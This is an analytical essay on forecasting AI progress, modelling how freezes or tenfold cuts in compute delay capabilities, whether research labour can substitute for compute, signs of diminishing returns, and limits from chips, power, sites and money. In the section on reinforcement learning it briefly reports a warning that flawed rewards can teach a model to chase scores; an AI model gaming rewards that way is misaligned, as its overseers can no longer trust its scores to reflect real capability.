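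The starting horizon is a larger source of error than the doubling time. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks have few or no successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty throughout the analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, that is 1.2 doublings, so the delay could be from 9 to 18 months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR's stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

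A more basic problem is that the model holds the ratio between compute growth and horizon growth constant. Horizon growth has sped up since 2024, and nobody outside the companies knows whether growth in R&D compute sped up with it. Suppose compute drives only the old trend of one doubling every seven months, and something else, such as reinforcement learning or AI's help with research, supplies the rest. The horizon now doubles three times a year, so compute would account for 1.7 of those doublings. Halving compute growth would remove about 0.9, leaving 2.1 doublings a year, or one every 5.6 months. The step to 167 hours would then take 19 months, a delay of five and a half months, which is less than half the first estimate.

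### When compute stops growing

A freeze on compute growth leads to the strictly logarithmic path described at the start. With X fixed in Jones's equation, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β)

where g₀ is the growth rate of algorithms when the freeze begins and t is the time since then. Suppose that algorithms had been improving threefold a year, which makes g₀ about 1.1, and that β is 1. After one year of frozen compute, they are 2.1 times as efficient instead of 3 times. After three years they are 4.3 times as efficient instead of 27, and after ten years 12 times instead of 59,000. Effective compute now grows by a fixed amount each year, so a capability index that follows its logarithm rises with the logarithm of time. Other values of β change the steepness but not the type of curve.

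This holds only if experimental compute is the sole input to research. The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project uses to predict when AI will automate its own development, also includes human and AI labour. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

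In an earlier run of the model with Daniel Kokotajlo's parameter values, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030. When experimental and training compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, it arrived in 2039. The wait from the start of 2027 therefore grew from about three years to twelve, a slowdown factor of four. The next stage, from Automated Coder to superintelligence, took more than five years instead of 1.3.

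By a rough calculation, losing larger training runs directly removes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from better algorithms, and it slows because research depends heavily on experimental compute. In the model, ten times as much experimental compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, while a hundred times as much coding labour only doubles it. Experimental compute was growing two- to threefold a year and the human workforce 1.5- to twofold, so compute supplied some 70% of the growth in research effort. Without that growth in compute, algorithmic progress gradually slows to about 30% of the rate it would have had, averaging roughly half over the first twelve years. Because only the algorithmic half of progress remains, and it runs at about half speed, overall progress is about four times slower than it would otherwise have been.

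The result depends heavily on when the freeze begins. When it began in 2029, the Automated Coder arrived in March 2031, after 2.2 years instead of 1.2. With so little time left, research already under way supplied most of the progress still needed.

That second run is now the better guide, because the 2030 baseline looks much too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This milestone is harder to reach than the older run's, since it requires that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If they are right, a freeze in January 2027 would be about as close to the milestone as the 2029 freeze was in the older run, and the delay would be nearer one year than nine. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*,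 also estimate a delay of about a year if, from January 2027, a company could use no more than 15% of its compute for capabilities research. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation. If progress is slower than these forecasts, the same freeze would cause a longer delay.

### Cutting compute tenfold

A cut in the level of compute needs a different calculation from slower growth in compute, and two shortcuts give the wrong answer. Many models multiply all accumulated training compute by the current efficiency of algorithms. Dividing that total by ten to represent a tenfold cut makes capability drop tenfold overnight, as if the developer had to delete its best model and retrain on a smaller budget. Leaving the total unchanged suggests that progress slows by only half or less, since better algorithms supply most of the growth, but it wrongly assumes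 that each new algorithm also improves training runs that finished years ago.

A better method, developed for use with the AI Futures Model, counts effective compute as it accumulates:

dE/dt = T · A

E is the effective compute behind the best model, T is the training compute available per year, and A is again algorithmic efficiency. The pace of progress, g, is the proportional growth rate of E, which equals T · A / E. Cutting T tenfold immediately cuts the pace tenfold. Because algorithms keep improving while E barely grows, the pace then recovers until E and A grow at the same rate.

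The lasting slowdown comes from comparing two developers at the same capability level. One keeps its present compute, and the other has a tenth of it for training, experiments and AI agents alike. Let ε be the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, which means that a tenfold cut divides effort by 10^ε. The growth rate of algorithms is effort divided by A^β, so the slowdown factor N between the two developers is

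N = 10^ε · (A_cut / A_full)^β

Once the recovery is over, g equals the growth rate of algorithms, and A equals g · E / T. The developer with less compute has the same E, a pace N times lower and a T ten times lower, so its algorithms must be 10/N times as efficient. Substituting this gives N = 10^ε · (10/N)^β, and solving for N gives

N = 10^((ε+β)/(1+β))

When β is close to zero, N is 10^ε, which reflects only the loss of research effort. When β is very large, better algorithms are almost impossible to find, so they can't make up for the missing training compute and N approaches ten.

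Simulations that draw parameters from the AI Futures Model's distributions give a median N of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. A survey of AI researchers produced the estimate that a tenfold change in compute changes research effort 2.5-fold, which makes ε about 0.4. The table shows N for that value.

| β, how fast ideas get harder to find | Slowdown factor N for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|
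| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 7.9 |

A β of about 1.7 reproduces the median. With ten times less compute, the developer does 2.5 times less research. It also has less compute for training, so it needs algorithms 1.7 times as efficient to reach any given capability. Those extra improvements make further progress about 2.4 times as hard, so progress is about six times slower overall (2.5 × 2.4). The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls by less than compute does, and well above twofold because the developer must find better algorithms to reach the same capability.

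If the elasticity stays constant, the formula also applies to smaller cuts. With these parameters, cutting compute by 50% slows progress 1.7-fold, and cutting it by 75% slows progress 2.9-fold. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a square-root relation and gives a factor of two for the 75% cut. Its formula includes only the slower pace of research, not the need for better algorithms to replace training compute.

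The factor of six compares a tenfold cut in compute with compute frozen at its present level. Compared with continued growth, the slowdown would be larger because it would also include the effect of the freeze. The factor also applies only in the long run. If algorithms had been improving tenfold a year and the cut eventually reduced that rate 2.5-fold, the rate would take about 14 months to climb from a tenth of its old level to half of its new long-run level. A cut that lasts only a year would therefore slow progress by more than a factor of six while it lasted.

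The true factor may be higher, because the model assumes that a developer can keep improving its best AI model indefinitely. Some advances require starting from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the compute. But if the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, when human labour still matters more, the median falls to about five.

### Can research labour replace compute?

All these estimates depend on what happens when AI supplies far more research labour but compute for experiments stays scarce. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research effort is

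R = (a · X^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where L is labour and a is the weight on experimental compute. If σ is above one, enough labour can make up for missing compute. If σ is below one, the scarcer input limits the result. As labour grows without bound, research effort then approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) · X.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an argument for such a ceiling. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, or a ρ of −0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing in this respect, algorithms could never improve more than about six times as fast as today (2^2.5, or 5.7, with equal weights in the formula), however many AI researchers a company ran. The comparison is weak because factories offer little evidence about how a research team would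 use a million extra programmers.

Direct evidence from AI companies is also inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ with two models and gets opposite results. Compute and labour are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but σ is close to zero in the alternative, which accounts for experiments that must grow along with the largest training runs. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which model is right.

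The dispute therefore depends on how large useful experiments have to be. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research could improve those extrapolations. A need for large experiments would hold back a large workforce of AI researchers. It would not necessarily make a compute freeze delay progress more, however, because a company that stops enlarging its training runs also stops needing larger experiments.

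Some algorithms give large gains only in large training runs, which is another way progress depends on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one method saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would disappear if training runs stopped growing. Davidson expects this part to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and training runs grow only modestly in that time. This is a guess about what companies do privately, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

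The case for labour is more intuitive. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total compute as today's leaders but fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects that company to make far less progress should also expect a company with many more, much faster researchers to make far more. The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but the size is less certain because losing researchers could slow progress much more than adding them speeds it up.

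Recent evidence somewhat favours giving labour more weight relative to compute. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive forecast in August gave this a probability below 4%. The AI Futures Model treats experimental compute as a tight bottleneck, and it would underestimate the speedup if it made that bottleneck too tight. However, Lifland and colleagues have not established the cause of the error, and other settings in the model could be wrong instead.

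The table works through the earlier examples using three answers. The middle row uses Whitfill and colleagues' calculation with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, in which halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The last row includes only the direct effect of slower growth in training compute. For the tenfold cut, β is 1.7 in every row, and ε is 1 in the first row, 0.4 in the middle row and 0 in the last.

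| What limits algorithmic research | Delay to 167 hours if compute growth halves | Slowdown factor for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 13.5 months | 10 |
| Both compute and labour | 11 months | 6 |
| Labour alone | 5 months | 4 |

Even if research needed no compute, a cut in compute would still slow progress considerably, because training needs it too. The last row is also less realistic for a deep cut than for slower growth. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a tenfold cut reduces experiments and also removes up to nine tenths of the AI labour. As AI takes over research, ε should rise towards one and the factor towards ten, even if labour and compute are good substitutes.

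The two views' predictions differ much more under a freeze. If compute is the bottleneck, algorithmic progress slows along the logarithmic path. If labour can replace compute, better algorithms let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits this loop into efficiency gains, which provide more AI research for each unit of compute, and capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper leaves out the need for experiments, and that need could still stop the loop.

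Without such a bottleneck, the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, the ratio that determines whether a growing AI workforce can more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If the ratio is above one, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At those values, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. A freeze before that point might cause a delay of a year or two, but a later freeze might only reduce the acceleration.

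For a halving of compute growth over the next year or two, the middle row is the most reasonable starting point, with the other two as a range. For a long freeze, a forecaster should give each of the two views its own probability and delay, because averaging them would hide the main uncertainty. Better data could narrow the gap between the views. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* suggests randomised trials, which could give some research teams extra compute and others extra labour and compare their results.

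## Estimating diminishing returns on investment

The delay estimates so far rely on past ratios between compute growth and capability growth. If each increase in compute starts to produce smaller capability gains, progress slows even when nobody restrains it and chips remain plentiful.

People who say that AI has reached diminishing returns can mean that error falls by smaller amounts as compute grows, as the scaling laws have always predicted, that a unit of compute adds less useful capability than it once did, or that a dollar of spending earns less money. Any of these can happen without the others. A company could train a far better model and still lose money because a rival sells something similar for less, and a very small fall in error could make a model useful for tasks it used to fail at.

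### What a scaling law predicts

Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the relation between loss and compute as a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A common form is

loss = L₀ + k · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L₀ is the loss floor, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. The part of the loss above the floor is the reducible error. Suppose that α is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which removes about 11% of it. The table starts from an arbitrary training cost of $10 million and holds prices and methods constant.

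| Compute | Training cost | Reducible error left | Error removed in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 100 | – |
| 10 | $100 million | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | $1 billion | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 70.8 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 63.1 | 7.7 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible error but costs ten times as much as the previous increase, so each extra dollar removes about one-eleventh as much error. Halving the reducible error takes roughly a million times as much compute (2^20).

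AI can still progress quickly under such a scaling law because compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient. A developer with a flat budget would therefore have ten times as much effective compute after about 18 months, enough to remove another 11% of the error. Shrinking gains along the scaling law are not in themselves evidence that progress is slowing.

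A bend in the line would be such evidence, because it would mean that α itself was falling. But bends are hard to detect when nobody knows the floor. Suppose loss starts at 1.0, the floor is 0.5 and α is 0.05. Tenfold more compute brings loss down to 0.946. An analyst who assumed no floor would fit a lower exponent to those two points, and the resulting prediction would be off by only 0.003 after the second tenfold increase and by 0.036 after the sixth.

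### Testing whether money buys less capability

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once illustrated sharply diminishing returns with AI-written computer programs. Increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to only about 80%, and a trillion to 90%. Much of this decline in returns is due to the ceiling at 100%. Capability indices correct for the ceiling with an S-shaped curve, which is equivalent to measuring the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, the first tenfold increase in budget adds 0.48, the second adds 0.29, and the last three add an average of 0.27 each, so returns drop once and then hold almost steady. Record pass rates had already exceeded CSET's figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

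A forecaster can test for falling returns by dividing the gain in a capability index by the number of tenfold increases in spending over the same period. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points in the year to August 2026. If spending on hardware grew 2.5-fold, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that is 0.4 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the index gained about 38 points per tenfold increase. If the index then rose by only 10 points on the same growth in spending, the gain would be 25 points per tenfold increase, and returns would have fallen by a third.

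Effective compute is the wrong input for this test because it includes algorithmic progress, which researchers infer largely from how much better models perform than expected for their compute. When models disappoint, the estimate of effective compute also falls, so the apparent return on it hardly changes. Spending, total R&D compute and staff numbers avoid this circularity, though outsiders rarely know how much of each goes into research.

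### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning (RL) and run-time reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The scaling laws for pretraining do not cover either method.

In September 2025, Toby Ord argued that RL gives a model far less to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does. Pretraining supplies the right answer for every token. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the right answer for a token carries at most about 16 bits. Late in training it carries about 3 bits, because the model can already guess much of the text. A pass-or-fail task yields at most one bit, and only at the end of the attempt. Early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per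 attempt, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord roughly guessed a million tokens per attempt, which makes the gap a factor of a million or more.

Easier tasks do not solve the problem. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is 50% but only 0.08 when p is 99%, so making a fairly reliable model very reliable is especially slow. The argument also implies that returns worsen as models improve. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the time horizon, each doubling of the horizon halves the information per token. A horizon that doubles every four months would cut it eightfold in a year.

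These figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn, and they don't measure how useful the information is. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, while much of the information in pretraining is the exact wording of text of little value. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit. Ord's best guess was that learning so little from each attempt would make progress narrower, with large gains on the tasks developers chose for training and small gains elsewhere.

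Results since then fit that guess better than they fit a general slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight growth curves predicted later models on four measures. On the capability index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused RL on that kind of test, though Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of RL and run-time reasoning because developers expanded both within a few months.

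RL can also raise a model's scores more than its usefulness. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that flawed rewards in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores.

A developer pays for training once but pays for run-time reasoning every time someone uses the model, so an answer that needs ten times as many tokens costs about ten times as much on every use. So far, falling prices have quickly offset this extra cost. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a result that needs ten times the usual budget today would fit within the usual budget in about 11 months.

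### The case that returns are shrinking

Stanford University's AI100 project, which asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years, published its third report on 10 November 2026. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel concludes that new, high-quality data for scaling is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

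This conclusion applies only to progress from larger training runs. Capability can keep rising at the old pace while returns to those runs fall, if algorithms and reasoning become the main sources of progress. The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 also makes it hard to argue that pretraining has stalled, although larger runs may account for some of that fall.

Naam (2026) argues more broadly, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that AI research gets harder as it advances and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Developers may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, cite returns to research effort of 1.2 to 1.9, above the value of one at which progress accelerates by itself. The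 estimates may differ partly because Chan and colleagues' figures assume fully automated research with enough compute for its experiments.

Naam still expects AI to advance extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself makes progress depend on growing inputs, but progress can continue as long as they grow. Naam also argues that AI progress shows no signs of acceleration. That is defensible if "acceleration" means runaway progress, but in April Epoch AI had already found a clear acceleration on three measures.

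Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and three colleagues looked for signs of exhaustion in computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 by measuring how unevenly researchers spread their attention across keywords (Popular AI, 2026, *Study of 7.2 million papers*). The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and 1 for complete concentration, rose from 0.26 to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. AI's share of the papers grew from about 40% to more than 55%. Of roughly 919,000 moves that researchers made between subfields, 54% ended in AI.

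Lu and colleagues also treated each lasting noun in the abstracts as an idea. They counted an idea as established once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. Their fitted curves suggest that each breakthrough, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, makes room for more ideas but is followed by a sharper decline.

The study is weak evidence about the next few years. Researchers can develop new methods without coining new nouns, and much industrial research is never published. Concentration can also be a sign of high returns, because researchers move to where they expect results. If the field is neglecting the ideas behind its next breakthrough, the harm will come when the current approach stops producing results, and the study gives no way to predict when that will happen.

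### Financial returns

There is stronger evidence that AI spending has yet to pay off than that it buys less capability. The AI100 panel finds that spending on chips and data centres is larger than in past investment booms, but it finds no benefit yet in national economic statistics or company results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes company revenue rising at historically fast rates alongside record spending on compute and infrastructure.

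Much of the benefit goes to users. Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers were getting $172 billion of value a year from generative AI by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier, mostly from tools that are free or nearly free. The falling costs that Roodman measured make models cheaper to run, but also let competitors offer the same performance cheaply within a year or two. One company's growth can also distort the industry's revenue trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributes the apparent acceleration in frontier AI revenue to Anthropic, whose growth might slow to the industry's rate now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

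Poor financial returns slow AI progress only if they lead investors to spend less. A forecaster should therefore treat them as a limit on spending, without changing the estimate of how much capability each dollar buys.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

METR's review of Anthropic is the main evidence that returns are not shrinking. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, which implies that the same growth in compute now brings more capability.

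METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, or 0.72 of the extra 0.9. By that estimate, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's additional help. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for this split and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

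The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before, or its models may have become better fitted to the benchmarks. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The review also does not show that a dollar now buys more progress, because total spending on experiments and staff may have grown faster than spending on training runs.

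Anthropic had been more cautious in public, reporting in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

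AI speeds up coding much more than it speeds up AI progress. In July, METR (2026) used a standard economic model to calculate how an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would affect a researcher's total output. If coding had taken half of the working time and the new code was as good as the old, total output would rise 2.8-fold (8^0.5). *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in engineering at 1.6-fold and the resulting speed-up in AI progress at only about 1.15-fold. One reason, according to O'Shei (2026) in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, is that engineers can write and debug experiments in hours, but each experiment still needs time on a cluster.

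Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations each, which is also evidence against diminishing returns. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed the figure on 4 December and added that some models used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the total includes RL. Several of these models advanced the frontier with that amount of compute, although Ord's ratios might suggest that RL needs enormous amounts to produce a frontier model.

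"Most" allows exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN's post suspects that the largest models, including Fable, used more. The figure also covers only each model's training. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource because experiments and synthetic data need so much of it. Anthropic's experience therefore shows high returns to research, but not how much compute that research used.

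### Which rate to assume

The best starting assumption for the next two years is constant returns, meaning that each tenfold increase in R&D spending adds as many points to Epoch AI's index as the last. The index has risen by roughly 15 points a year since mid-2024, and METR's all-developer estimate suggests a modest acceleration. Research may well be getting harder, as Naam argues, with AI's help making up the difference. The assumption already includes both effects, so a forecaster who adopts it should not adjust again for either.

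The table shows what happens if returns fall instead. It assumes that spending keeps growing at its present rate and that constant returns would add 15 points a year.

| Yearly fall in returns | Points below trend after one year | After two years | Years to gain 45 points | Most the index could ever gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | No limit |
| 10% | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 135 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 60 |
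| 30% | 4.5 | 12.2 | Never | 35 |

If returns fall by the same percentage every year, the index approaches a ceiling, because the yearly gains add up to a finite sum. Assuming a 30% annual fall therefore implies a plateau within a few years, which the forecaster may not intend. If the index instead grows logarithmically, the percentage fall gets smaller over time and the index never stops rising. A 10% annual fall is a reasonable cautious case for a short forecast, but the evidence so far does not support 20% or more.

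A leading model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so one year of data could not rule out a 20% fall in returns, but two years probably could. The assumption of constant returns would be wrong if new models from several developers were about 8 points below trend at the end of 2028 even though R&D spending had kept growing at its old rate. If spending had also slowed, the shortfall would not show that returns had fallen.

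Some signs of diminishing returns could appear sooner. The cost of a given level of performance might start falling much more slowly than 13-fold a year, or loss might stop improving even as training runs grew. Gains might also become limited to tasks that a computer can score, and the index would then overstate progress on other tasks. The assumption of constant returns would be too pessimistic if the all-developer acceleration rose from 1.4 towards Anthropic's 1.9 without faster growth in spending.

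## Estimating limits on chips, power, sites and money

Even with constant returns, AI will keep progressing at its present pace only if developers can keep buying more compute. That requires chips, memory, electricity, sites and money together, so the scarcest of these, called the binding constraint, limits how fast the supply of compute can grow.

Different inputs can limit growth at different times, because some take much longer to expand than others. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe a country that grows quickly because it has plenty of chips, then stalls because it lacks the electricity or water to run them. They expect limits like these to give AI growth an S-shape, although their model is qualitative and gives no dates.

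To compare inputs, a forecaster can convert each into the compute it would support:

new compute = min(chips × performance per chip, power × performance per watt, money × performance per dollar)

Computing capacity is usually measured in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Rental prices give a hint about which limit is tightest. If chips or power are short, prices rise and developers ration their customers' use. Prices fall and chips sit idle when money or demand is short.

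AI computing power seemed to be in short supply for much of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours, and that OpenAI started closing its video service Sora while demand for its coding assistant surged.

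### Chips and memory

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The compute added each quarter is a better guide to future growth. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are still expanding fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

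AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, shows how to forecast compute supply by combining separate growth rates. It assumed that chips would improve 1.35-fold a year and production would grow 1.65-fold, so total compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. Starting from 10 million H100 equivalents, compute would reach about 22 million at the end of 2025, which is close to the actual figure, and 100 million at the end of 2027.

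Chipmakers can't speed up much at short notice. Upgrading an existing plant takes about two years, partly because the machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

Chips also need fast memory. When a model writes text, the chips must reread its stored weights at each step, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that this usually takes longer than the calculation. But this limit is loosening, because the memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing 4.1-fold a year while their computing power is growing 3.4-fold. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents grew almost twice as much as compute did. The risk is that memory manufacturers raise prices, which would reduce the compute that each dollar buys. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*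 (2026) relays a warning from the bank Jefferies that only three companies supply the main type of memory chip, and that tight supply lets them charge more.

Customers and researchers compete for compute. The *compute crunch* analysis estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, about three times as fast as supply, though its measures of demand are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and R&D in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. If a company's total compute quadruples in a year while the R&D share falls from a half to a third, its R&D compute grows only 2.7-fold. Forecasting R&D compute therefore requires forecasting both the total supply and how companies will divide it.

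### Electricity

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Power tripled each year while compute roughly quadrupled, so performance per watt improved by about a third a year. If that improvement continued but power only doubled each year, compute could still grow about 2.7-fold a year.

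*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If recent trends continue, the largest training runs would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the biggest power plants produce.

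The world can generate enough electricity for AI, which Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects will use between 1% and 2.5% of the total by 2030. It is harder to get a gigawatt to one place by a given date. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that the American grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. Amir (2026), in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*, reports that the research firm Gartner similarly thinks access to power could be the limit by 2030.

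Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Developers can avoid some of the wait with gas turbines that bypass the grid, or with solar panels and batteries. They can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. These options cost more or complicate the work, so a power shortage is more likely to slow growth than to stop it.

### Sites and local votes

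Developers now take the largest data centres from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but its list of planned sites shows a gap after SpaceX's Colossus 2, which reached 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. The next much larger site, at 2.0 million, is due in October 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million in January 2028, three to four months later than the old trend implied. Total capacity can keep growing in the meantime, since developers plan to bring at least three other sites to about a million each in late 2026.

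Local opposition could widen such gaps. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures across 10 states that restrict construction in various ways. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

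These are counts of measures and don't show how many megawatts were lost, so the lost capacity has to be estimated. Suppose that refusals block 10% of a year's planned American capacity. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, so roughly 7% of new capacity worldwide would be missing. When total compute triples each year, two thirds of it is new at the end of the year, so the world would have about 5% less compute than planned. At that growth rate, the world would make up the shortfall in about two weeks. Even if refusals blocked half of all planned American capacity, the delay would be about three months.

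Most of the blocked capacity would probably move elsewhere. A town's vote does not bind the next town, and developers are also building in the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Portugal, though export controls on chips affect how much can go abroad. If three quarters of the blocked capacity moved, the permanent loss in the first case would equal only a few days of growth. Moving still takes time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that a site with a large power connection and permits is worth far more than an empty field, and a developer turned away late may have to queue for both again.

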